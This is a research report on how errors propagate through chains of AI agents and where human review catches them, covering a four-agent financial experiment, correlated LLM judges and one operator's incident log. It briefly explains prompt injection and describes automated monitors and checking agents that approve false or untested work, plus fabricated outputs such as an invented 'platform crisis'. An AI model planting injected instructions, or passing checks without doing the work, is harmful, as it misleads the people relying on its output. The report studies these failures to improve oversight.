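# Human review as the last check on errors in autonomous multi-agent systems

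## How errors travel between AI agents and where people check them

Human review of AI output means that a person reads, tests or approves it before other people rely on it. Review gets harder when an organisation chains several AI systems together. A false statement can enter at an early step, be rewritten several times and end up in a finished document that reads well, without any program raising an alarm. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a production system in which a person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the failures that had given no warning.

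An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text, combined with instructions, a record of its work so far, and tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents work in turn or together, each using what others produced. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input.

### One wrong figure and four agents

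*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example from financial reporting in which four agents work in sequence. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst agent computes changes and ratios, a writer agent turns these into prose, and a reviewing agent checks the draft.

Boeing's true cost of goods sold in the example is $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion, about 13% too high. The analyst agent has no access to the filing, so it uses the $71.2 billion figure and calculates an 8.3% increase from the year before. The writer agent then writes of "significant cost headwinds" and attributes the false increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewing agent has the draft but not the filing, so it checks whether the statements are consistent with each other. They are, and it approves the analysis as well structured and soundly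 reasoned.

Only the researcher's step went wrong, and the other three agents followed their instructions. But the work needed to catch the error changed at every handoff. Right after the researcher's step, anyone with the filing could catch it by comparing two numbers. After the analyst's step, a checker would have to work back from a percentage. After the writer's step, the checker would first have to notice that a remark about supply chains rests on a number. Singh and Pawar confirmed by experiment that errors get harder to detect along the way. The pipeline also doesn't pass on provenance, a record of which source or agent each statement came from, so nothing in the final draft points back to the line in the filing.

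### Fabricated and injected content

Fabricated content, which researchers usually call hallucination, is a false statement, figure, quotation or source that a model produced itself, whatever the cause. It can occur without an attacker, as in one of Wu's incidents, where a logging bug saved an error page in place of news and a model wrote it up as an industry crisis. Injected content is false or malicious material that an attacker, another agent or an experimenter puts into the pipeline from outside an agent's own work. The $71.2 billion figure is fabricated if the researcher agent misread the filing, and injected if somebody altered the number after the agent had finished. The analyst agent receives the same text in both cases.

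In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, to make the system follow it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no reliable marker separating them.

Errors from hallucination and from indirect prompt injection can look alike downstream. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, links both to conversations that restart with their context lost and to work that drifts from its goal. The origin still matters to a reviewer. Comparing the text with its source will usually expose a fabricated figure, but it can miss injected content because someone may have tampered with the source itself. The reviewer therefore has to check where the material came from as well as whether the text matches the source.

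### Why automated checks can pass while the content is false

Checks in these systems are often weak, and sometimes absent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (complete logs of what the agents wrote and did) from seven multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts closely read 150 of the traces and identified 14 failure modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The modes fall into three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and problems with task verification. In a test, an LLM's labels matched the experts' well but not perfectly, and the LLM then labelled the full collection.

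Verification problems accounted for 23.5% of the failures. Agents ended the task too early in 6.2% of cases, checked nothing or only part of the work in 8.2%, and checked it wrongly in 9.1%. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company, produced a chess program that compiled and went through review but had bugs when it ran, because no step had tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues noticed that many checking agents looked only at whether code compiled or contained leftover to-do notes, even when their prompts asked for a thorough check. ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6% when the researchers added a step that compared its product with the purpose of the task.

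These frameworks ran mostly on older models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generation, but the weakness persists in newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to newer models and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, it found incorrect verification in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. In *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures were plausible-looking but unusable answers that triggered no error signal and were found only when someone inspected the output.

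Better checking prompts would probably help with some of this. But even a thorough automated check can pass a false statement, for three reasons that a stricter prompt does not remove.

One simple reason errors get past a checking agent is that it often receives only the previous agent's text, without the material behind it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the effect of this using LLM judges, which are language models asked to find errors in other models' output. They varied only the material each judge received. In one example, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant answered that its sources did not allow an estimate. A judge that received only this answer found no fault with it in three separate runs. When given the three passages the assistant had worked from, the same judge flagged the answer because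 one passage included a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The pattern held across a larger collection of claims with human labels. The measure here is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, on which guessing scores 0.5. Three judges without the source scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With the source they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, so buying a better judge made up for very little of what the missing source took away. (Even with the source, of course, a score below 0.8 leaves a good many errors standing.)

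A judge without the source can also do harm if its complaints go back to the agent for revision. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers in response to a judge that could not read the list of requirements the answers had to meet. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%. The three work for a company, Hosho. They report that most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory failed, but the comparison of judges with and without sources doesn't depend on the theory.

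A check without the source can test whether a draft is consistent, but not whether it is true. The Boeing draft is consistent because the percentage follows from the figure and the prose follows from the percentage. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an LLM judge's verdict depends on the answer it has for comparison. Experts graded 1,200 AI answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, and LLM judges then graded the same answers. Agreement between experts and judges is given as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On questions that GPT-4o, one of the models in the test, could answer, kappa was 0.69 when the judges had a correct answer written by a person, 0.46 when they had no reference answer, and 0.21 when they had a reference deliberately edited to be wrong. In a pipeline, the earlier agent's text plays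 much the same part as that reference, though the experiment did not involve a pipeline.

The checking model may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the text. Krumdick and colleagues found that, without a correct reference, model judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts on questions it could not answer correctly was 0.16, little better than chance.

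Using a different company's model as the judge helps less than one would hope, because models often make the same mistakes. A judge that has the same wrong answer as the writer will mark it correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. This agreement was more common among more accurate models.

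Recent frontier models show the same thing. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses on a set of test pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. To express how much evidence such a panel carries, the three researchers use the formula

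n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges ρ was 0.56, so together they carried about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Ten smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, carried about as much as 3.5. This doesn't make a panel useless, and the majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93% of the time. It means that three approvals are much weaker evidence than they appear to be, and weakest exactly on the statements that such models tend to get wrong.

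Two of these reasons also apply to people. Like the reviewing agent, a person who receives only the finished Boeing report can check little more than whether it is internally consistent. But the person may have knowledge that no agent in the pipeline had, and may be able to open the filing.

### Where a person can check, and what the check requires

A review point is a place where work stops until a person or a program has checked it. A person can check at five places, but the last comes too late to stop an error. The table traces the Boeing figure through all five.

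| Place | What the person examines | The Boeing figure at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The task, the agents' roles and the sources they may use | It does not exist yet, but the plan can require a page reference for every number |
| Handoff | One agent's output, before the next agent uses it | "$71.2 billion", which a look at the filing refutes |
| Single action | One command, payment, message or code change that an agent proposes | It matters here only if an agent acts on it, for instance by placing a trade |
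| Release | The finished product, immediately before it reaches anyone outside the organisation | An 8.3% rise and a remark about supply chains |
| After release | What outsiders have already received | A published claim that the organisation can only correct |

Release here means sending, publishing, merging code or executing a command when the effect reaches outsiders. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the three MAST categories to identify where human judgement can enter: the specifications each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for calling the joint work complete. Approval of single actions belongs on the list too, because agents can act outside the system long before the work is complete. Even with a person at every handoff, somebody still has to review the whole at release because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes, accidents can come from the interaction of parts that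 each work as designed.

A reviewer at the right point in the process can still approve an error. The reviewer needs the sources, the knowledge to judge them, enough time, and the authority to stop the release.

Reviewers may not need the whole source to find errors. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, an LLM judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% of the errors it found with the whole text. It did 2 to 5 percentage points worse when the source was buried among ten irrelevant documents. The study did not test human reviewers, but it seems a fair guess that a reviewer with the right page open does better than one with a link to a large folder.

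People need knowledge to read that page, but even with it they may not be certain whether an answer is correct. Krumdick and colleagues gave experts reference solutions and let them look things up, though not with chatbots. They collected three verdicts on each answer. All three were the same clear "correct" or "incorrect" for only 54% of the answers, and 14% ended with no usable consensus.

The traces that the MAST experts read averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the first 150. Hardly any organisation will pay for that much reading of routine output. In practice reviewers skim, and their attention declines further when they have to approve many items, most of them harmless, an effect known as approval fatigue.

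Power is the easiest of the four to forget. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a newer taxonomy of failures between agents, lists "detection without consequence" as a separate failure mode. The same can happen when a human reviewer can comment on a draft but not hold it back, or objects after a scheduled job has sent the email. The six cases that follow put people at different places in the table, and this report compares the cases by which of these four things each reviewer had.

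## An experiment with false figures in a four-agent financial report

The Boeing example comes from an experiment with no human review. Singh and Pawar altered figures in the first agent's output, let the other agents work with them, and used programs to look for the false figures at every stage. Because they knew every alteration, they could count how many reached the finished report, which is hard to do with errors that models make on their own.

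The paper went through a quick review for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The workshop's web page, FAGEN's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026), lists a submission deadline of 11 May and decisions on 22 May. But the paper includes enough raw numbers to redo the main calculations, and the results support some of its conclusions better than others.

### The agents and the altered figures

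The four agents had the same roles as in the Boeing example, and only the researcher worked from the filings. The writer's reports were 300 to 500 words long.

The assignments came from FinanceBench, a collection of 150 questions about real company filings with expert answers. Singh and Pawar dropped ten questions that produced no numbers to alter, and had a model expand the other 140 into assignments with several parts. Once the researcher agent had finished an assignment, a script altered two or three numbers in its text. That made 346 false figures in all, of which 270 were dollar amounts, 49 percentages and 27 other large numbers. The script moved percentages by 3 to 12 points and everything else by 15% to 40%, up or down at random. (Boeing's false figure is off by 12.8%, outside that range, so it is best read as an illustration.)

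The false figures were injected to stand in for figures a model might fabricate. This makes the errors possible to count, but randomly shifted numbers may not resemble the errors a model makes. For example, if a researcher agent copies last year's cost into this year's row, the number still appears in the filing, and a program that looks for matching numbers could miss the error. Singh and Pawar also left out alterations below 5%. They think errors this small may be more common in some fields, and they expect their checks to catch fewer of them.

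### Detection from stage to stage

In the first experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and two checkers examined every agent's output. One was an AI judge, GPT-4o, which was told to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims but had no source to check them against. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the true values, drawn from the FinanceBench answers, the supporting passages from the filings, and the researcher's text before the alteration.

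| Output examined | The Boeing figure in it | AI judge without source | Program with true values | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | $71.2 billion | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | An 8.3% increase | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | "Cost headwinds" from supply chain disruptions | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewing agent | The same text, approved | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

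Most of the loss in detection occurred when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. In the Boeing example, a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that the cost was about $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure of $63.1 billion is a fall of about 4%. To notice this, a checker needs the previous year's figure and has to redo the calculation. The writer then explains an increase that, on the example's own numbers, never happened. The reviewing agent changes little in the text, and detection stays almost the same at this last step.

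Singh and Pawar's table shows that the judge found about 32 false figures in the final report that the program had missed, even though the program had the true values. The program's results therefore can't be the theoretical ceiling for detection, as Singh and Pawar treat them. Matching numbers is only one way to find an error, because a false claim can also be implausible or contradict another sentence.

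Neither checker found 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%) in the final report. The paper describes these as surviving undetected, which may overstate the problem because some may no longer have been in the text. In a later experiment with a different model, Singh and Pawar tracked how many altered figures remained without any checking. The share fell from 92.2% in the analyst's output to 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the final report, as agents left figures out while rewriting. If something similar happened in the first experiment, part of the fall in detection comes from figures the agents had left out.

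The count can also err in the other direction. It seems to depend on finding the altered value itself, so a report that keeps the 8.3% increase but omits the $71.2 billion would count as free of the error. The published numbers aren't enough to correct for either effect.

The paper also does not give the judge's false alarm rate. A judge that flags half of all claims at random will find about half of the errors, so a detection rate of 50.9% could be fairly good or nearly worthless, depending on how many correct figures the judge also flagged.

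Some independent evidence suggests that errors in prose are harder to find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for scientific papers that found 66.7% of the errors planted in formulas and 55.9% of those in running text. The test used only 90 errors and put different ones in different places, whereas Singh and Pawar followed the same error through several forms.

A stronger judge catches more false figures at the start of the pipeline. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's altered output to four other models, again without sources. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the false figures, and Qwen3.5, the best of the four, found 87.0%. Qwen3.5 caught more of the altered percentages (98.0%) than of the altered dollar amounts (85.6%). A large company's costs can plausibly be 15% higher or lower, so a judge can't tell from plausibility alone which value is in the filing. Based on GPT-4o's decline,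 the paper projects that Qwen3.5 would find only 60% to 65% of the false figures in the final report, but nobody tested this.

### Checks at the handoffs and a check at the end

For the last experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it in three versions. The first had no checks, and the second had an end check, a program that compared the numbers in the finished report with the true values. The third had the same kind of program at each of the three handoffs. Whenever a handoff check found a false figure, it attached a note with the correct one and an instruction for the next agent to use it.

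| | No check | End check | Handoff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report (survival rate) | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figure left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

With the handoff checks, 56 of the 346 false figures remained in the final reports, compared with 210 with no check. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large.

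Quality appears to have suffered, fairly clearly because removing false figures left gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where the checks caught a false figure, the next agent deleted it without putting in the correct one. The checks almost never objected to a correct figure (one case in 266). The evaluator that scored the reports judged internal consistency and had no access to the correct figures, so a coherent report about Boeing's imaginary cost increase would score well and one with a missing number would lose points.

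The size of the loss in quality is uncertain. The end check could not change the text, so the versions with an end check and with no check were in effect the same pipeline run twice. Their scores still differed by 0.28 points in quality and 2.3 percentage points in survival, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. Singh and Pawar put the loss in quality at 0.51 points by comparing 3.93 with the end-check version's 4.44. Compared with the version that had no check, the loss is 0.23 points, which is smaller than the 0.28-point difference between the two equivalent runs.

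The check after the researcher's step flagged 261 false figures and missed 85. The analyst's output still contained 243 false figures, so the check had already flagged at least 158 of them, though the analyst may sometimes have quoted the false value next to the correct one. The check after the analyst's step flagged 179 figures, and the first check had already flagged at least 174 of those. The number of false figures in the text dropped sharply, to 85, only after this repeated warning.

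Singh and Pawar conclude that the check after the researcher is worth more than the other two combined, and that an organisation short of resources can skip the one after the writer. The check after the researcher found nearly everything the three checks found. But Singh and Pawar never ran a pipeline with that check alone, and the numbers above suggest that the analyst would have ignored many of its corrections. An organisation dividing a limited review budget would want to know both where an error first becomes visible and whether the next agent acts on the correction.

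There is less evidence on errors that models make on their own. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system in which a planning agent writes acceptance criteria for each agent's output before the work starts. The system outperformed the next-best agents by up to 4.05% on a set of hard programming tasks and 9.8% on olympiad problems. These gains are in completed tasks and can't be compared directly with survival rates. They do suggest that the benefit is smaller when nobody has planted two or three large errors in every assignment.

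### Why multiplying escape probabilities is too optimistic

The escape probability of a check is the chance that an error passes it unnoticed. The check after the researcher flagged 75.4% of all false figures, which gives an escape probability of 24.6%. For the check after the analyst it was 48.3%, and for the check after the writer 89.3%. Singh and Pawar multiply the three to predict how many errors survive:

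s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to rounding, units and number formats, which can make a check miss a false figure. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because 10.6% and 16.2% measure different things. The first is the product, which predicts the share of errors that no check flags. The second is the share of errors still in the final text, which also excludes unflagged figures that agents dropped.

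The prediction should be compared with the number of false figures that no check flagged. In the same results, all checks together flagged 76.9% of the false figures. The other 23.1% amounts to 80 figures, while the formula predicts about 37.

The formula goes wrong by assuming that an error which has passed one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Without that assumption, each later probability has to apply only to the errors that got through before:

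P(no check flags the error) = P(passes check 1) × P(passes check 2, given that it passed check 1) × P(passes check 3, given that it passed both)

The two later checks flagged five of the 85 figures that passed the check after the researcher. If the checks had been independent, they would have flagged about 48. The other 80 figures, about 94% of the 85, passed both later checks. Multiplying the 24.6% of figures that passed the first check by 0.94 gives the observed 23.1% that passed all three.

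This is what one would expect from running the same program three times. If it fails to match "71200" in a table of millions to "$71.2 billion" at one handoff, it will fail again at the next. Singh and Pawar also use the formula to predict survival of 8% to 12% in a pipeline with six agents and a check at every handoff. Their data give little reason to expect survival that low, because the additional checks would mostly miss the same figures.

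Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case, in which each error has its own probability α of getting past a given kind of check. The share of errors that pass k such checks is the average of αᵏ. This is larger than the average α raised to the power k, unless α is the same for every error, because the first check tends to remove the easy errors and leave mostly those it is bad at finding.

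If each check misses a random quarter of all errors, three checks leave about 1.6% of them. If every check misses the same quarter, 25% remain no matter how many checks are added. Singh and Pawar's checks were close to the second case.

The gap can get very large with more checks. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are correct at the start, each check catches 70% of the errors on average, and the verdicts of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, but a calculation that assumes the checks are independent gives 0.24%. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the example doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

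Han proposes changing the kind of check or the evidence it relies on. How much another model adds depends on how an organisation combines the results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families vote on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel carried about as much information as two independent voters and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. This agrees with what Hossain and colleagues found for frontier models.

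Only one reviewer has to find each error, so partial overlap among reviewers does less damage in a search for errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He did not count false alarms, and combining the findings of many systems also combines their false alarms, which somebody then has to read.

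### What the result means for a human reviewer at the end

Singh and Pawar's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that checking at the end fails because the information needed to verify the original claim is gone by then. The end check could flag a false figure, but it could not correct or stop the report, and no agent or person received the flag, so the survival of false figures could not have fallen however many the check found. Unlike the end check, the handoff checks could change the text, although the paper describes placement as the only difference.

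The 89.3% escape probability is weak evidence too. It comes from a pipeline in which earlier checks had already run, and it counts every false figure that was no longer in the text as one that escaped. The writer's output still contained 85 of the 346 altered figures, and the check flagged 37. If those 37 were all among the 85, it caught about 44% of those present. Checking late is harder, but in the first experiment, where no check had removed anything, a similar program still found 65.0% of the false figures in the writer's output and 67.1% in the final report.

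A human reviewer could be given the filing and a veto, both of which the end check lacked. The reviewer could then recompute the 8.3%, ask where the supply chain explanation came from, and hold back the report until someone had an answer. The reviewer would also need to find only one false figure to block a report. Most of the reports contained two or three, so the chance of noticing at least one is higher than the chance of noticing any particular one, and finding one is a good reason to check the rest.

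These results, including the 67.1%, do not show how many errors a person would find. The program compared numbers against a list of correct values, while a person can get tired and has to find the right page in the filing. The pipeline keeps no record of where each figure came from to help with that search. Singh and Pawar suggest passing figures on in fixed fields with their citations attached, which might prevent much of the loss, but they did not test this.

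In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko had sixty students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to prevent hasty reading. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. Meeting in groups of three raised the figure to 83%, but only by pooling what the members had already found. If the three had missed errors independently, they would have found about 95% between them (1 − 0.37³), so people seem to share blind spots too. The participants were students checking a spreadsheet, so the percentages may not carry over to the review of financial reports.

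For a reviewer who has only the finished report, the nearest thing the experiment has to a measurement is the AI judge's 50.9%.

The three handoff checks needed no person and together added about 0.9 seconds to a run. But they worked because they had the true values. In ordinary use, somebody has to supply a trustworthy reference, usually the filing itself. If one exists, a program can compare the numbers before the analyst uses them, and the person reviewing the final report can focus on claims that have no single number to match, such as the reason for a cost increase.

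### An experiment in which errors became fewer

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) also followed false statements along chains of agents, and report that chains reduce such statements. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote a new version.

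To measure errors, the researchers split each answer into individual claims. They scored each claim from 0 to 1 based on its similarity to reference facts and an AI judge's verdict. A higher score meant the claim had less support. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

They also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as errors, made 7.3% worse, and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, it distorted or removed something that had been right.

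Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769 while the error score improved. Deletion helps explain this odd result. A claim that resembles none of the reference facts counts as unsupported even if it is true, so an agent can improve the score by cutting details and staying close to well-known facts.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement from 0.422 to 0.272 comes from the length of the chain and how much from ending with a model that scores better on this measure. The averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and Llama 3 70B always went third, because GPT-5.3's average matches the two scores for first place and Llama's average over all its answers is identical to the score for third place.

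Comparing different orders helps to separate the effect of position from that of the model. When GPT-5.3 went last, it scored 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. When Llama went last, the scores were 0.263 and 0.271. On these numbers, position in the chain accounts for a little more than half of the improvement and the choice of model for the rest. The paper does not give the number of runs for each order. It also mentions tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but includes no results for them.

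The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the number of false figures also fell without any check, from 346 to 210. By "snowball" they mean that errors became harder to detect, and they did not count how many new false statements came from each altered figure. The remaining difference probably comes from the information available to the agents. A model is trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis and, given the original question, can often correct an earlier answer. It is much less likely to have learned one company's cost of goods sold to within a few percent, and Singh and Pawar's later agents had no filing to check.

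Access to documents mattered in the general-knowledge test as well. Jamshidi and colleagues compared their chains with a single model that first retrieved relevant documents. Its error score was higher than that of the three-agent chain, at 0.352, but it had the best factual accuracy of all the methods they compared, 0.815 against 0.769 for the chain. (Another table in the paper gives 0.333 and 0.798 for what appears to be the same method, with no explanation, so the exact margin is uncertain.)

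## A personal assistant whose owner found the failures its tests missed

Researchers can count an error in a system that people use every day only after somebody has noticed it, because there is no list of errors like the one Singh and Pawar had for their experiment. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, June 2026) describes 22 such incidents in a personal assistant that Wu built and operates, and whose output Wu reads.

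The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs that collect research papers and notes, have language models summarise or connect them, and send the results to a phone through WhatsApp. Unlike the team that wrote about Boeing, it has no agents with fixed roles, but some jobs hand one model's output to another. By the end of the eight-week study, it had 4,286 unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected one, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the system follows Wu's written rules.

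A failure was included in the collection if the system's indicators showed no problem while it lasted, or if it set off an alarm that gave no information a person could act on. Wu sorted the incidents into five classes with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which also helped write the paper. Nobody else repeated the sorting, though the full incident reports are public. Wu thinks other people might judge two or three cases differently.

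### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

One job, which Wu calls "dream", runs at night. A language model goes through about 290 notes in portions and extracts the notable points, and a later step has a model look for connections among them. One of its reports described a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that existed only in the report. (Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and data.) The report came about as follows:

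1. Text that the assistant had copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The program that writes requests to the language model failed at this character and sent off a request that broke off in the middle.
3. The component that forwards requests could not read it and replied "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", a routine message about a badly formed request.
4. A logging function printed this message to standard output, the channel on which a program normally delivers its results. The script that had started the step saved everything on that channel as findings from the notes.
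5. The model in the later step received a list of error messages where it expected findings. Its instructions told it to look for connections across fields, and it wrote a confident analysis of trouble at a well-known platform.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as an ordinary digest.

As with the Boeing figure, the error was easiest to catch before a model rewrote it. A search for "HTTP Error" would have found it after step 4, but after step 5 a checker needed to know something about Hugging Face to spot it.

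Wu divides the causes of such incidents into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the problem and a concealer that hides it. Here the trigger was the malformed character. Removing such characters helps only until some other fault produces an error message. A three-character change to the logging function was more effective because it sent log messages to standard error, a separate channel that the script did not save as findings.

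Another fabrication occurred without a malfunction. The model writing an evening digest received, as background, a list of the day's research papers relevant to Wu's project. It inferred that the project must have been released, announced a community release under a version number that existed only in the project's internal change log, and invented a source label for the news. The papers were real, but the list didn't include a note explaining what it was or where it came from, and the model made up those details.

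### Fail-plausible output

Engineers call it a gray failure when a system works badly for its users but its monitoring shows no problem. Wu uses "fail-plausible" for the more deceptive variant, in which the system turns the failure into believable text and delivers it.

A missing reply is easier to notice than a faulty message that looks normal. In one incident, an agent saved its notes in a file whose name had a special meaning to the software. As long as the file had any content, the model answered every message with a code that meant "nothing to report", and another component removed that code before sending, so Wu got no replies for 13 hours. Anyone waiting for an answer will notice that sooner or later. The report of the platform crisis arrived on time and in the usual form, so nothing prompted the reader to look for a fault.

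Only four of the 22 incidents were fabrications, and they differed considerably. In one, the assistant had stored a technical alert in the chat history. When Wu asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as an open task and told Wu to give a system program full access to the disk. Following such fabricated advice could do more damage than believing a false news item.

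The remaining fabrication came from a simple text filter rather than a model. A weekly review job fell back on the filter when its model call failed, and the filter sent out leftover headings as if they were the review. The job's status file recorded that a model had written it. The fabricated review passed casual inspection for weeks, even though the human reader had caught many other failures.

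### Who noticed, and after how long

Unit tests caught almost none of the silent failures, while a person reading the output found roughly 70%. The table's other rows give descriptions instead of numbers, rating discovery by running code in its real environment as "high" and discovery by the system's own monitoring as "rising". So the 70% is an estimate by the person who noticed most of the failures, and Wu warns that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

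The near-zero figure for unit tests is weak evidence about their value, as Wu partly concedes. A fault that a test catches before the code runs never becomes a silent incident, so the collection leaves out the tests' successes. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that once a failure had got past the tests, looking at the product often revealed it, while running the tests again did not.

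Wu quotes three typical complaints: a digest looked shallow, a message arrived in the wrong number of parts, and yesterday's analysis never came. None of them is about a false statement. The 70% covers all classes of failure, most of which had nothing to do with whether a text was true, so it doesn't measure the chance that a person spots a fabrication.

According to Wu, incidents stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. Some of the cases below come from Wu's own posts about the system. For example, Wu's *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (2026) describes the job that never started.

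| Failure | What the owner could see | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's notes landed in a reserved file | No replies | 13 hours |
| Nobody entered a new analysis job in the schedule | No analysis | 48 hours |
| Notifications went to a placeholder phone number | No notifications | 3 days |
| The program that watches the other jobs stopped | Nothing unusual | 7 days |
| A text filter replaced the weekly review | A plausible review | Weeks |
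| Backups to an external disk failed | Nothing unusual | 60 days |

In these six cases, failures that left an obvious gap lasted hours or days, while those that left no gap lasted a week or longer. Six is too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Wu's explanation that failures last longer the further they are from where anyone looks. The complexity of the code mattered much less. The review also appeared only once a week, so the reader had few chances to become suspicious.

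The ends of the range are less certain than they appear. The paper mentions a nine-hour outage that the alarms also missed, which is shorter than the supposed minimum. It also describes the 60 days of failed backups as a silence in one place and an investigation in another. For several weeks, somebody evidently knew of the problem and was testing explanations for it. The operating system was blocking both the backups and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal during the diagnosis. Part of the 60 days was therefore spent looking for the cause of a failure someone had already noticed.

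On the other hand, the study leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by its end, so the true range may be longer. These would include any fail-plausible text that its reader believed.

### Why the tests passed

A unit test needs an expected result. A programmer can write one in advance for a function that splits a message into parts, but not for a nightly report on connections among 290 notes. A program can easily check that the job started, finished without an error code and produced a recent file, but the dream job could pass all of those checks on the night of the platform crisis.

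The tests also often missed failures they could have caught. In April, after a run of failures, Wu found 22 points where the system's behavior didn't match its documentation and settings. For instance, the settings limited the model to 12 tools, but it received 18 with every request because the code never read the limit. Four layers of checks had missed all 22 discrepancies because they verified that a setting or schedule entry existed, not that it was correct.

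The next day Wu traced three days of missing notifications to schedule entries that lacked a short prefix. Without it, the jobs could not load the real phone number and sent their messages to a placeholder. Wu later distinguished three levels of checking: whether something exists in the code, whether it works when the system runs, and whether it achieves its purpose. The second level can't detect a job that runs correctly but produces a wrong result. The third may require someone to confirm that the message arrived and made sense.

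At that time the system had 692 unit tests, all passing. The 4,286 in the paper is the count at the end of the study, so the April failures got past far fewer tests than the headline number suggests. (The posts and the paper also disagree about the system's age. One April post claims 12 months in production, and the paper dates continuous production from March 2026.)

Some tests passed because they were based on the programmer's mistaken assumption. In one incident, 12 tests used a style of heading that the real program never produced. All 12 passed, but Wu received three message parts instead of four.

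Other studies also find that agents can pass a check without doing the job. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one run in six. The failures mainly involved code that passed its unit tests but didn't meet the security requirements.

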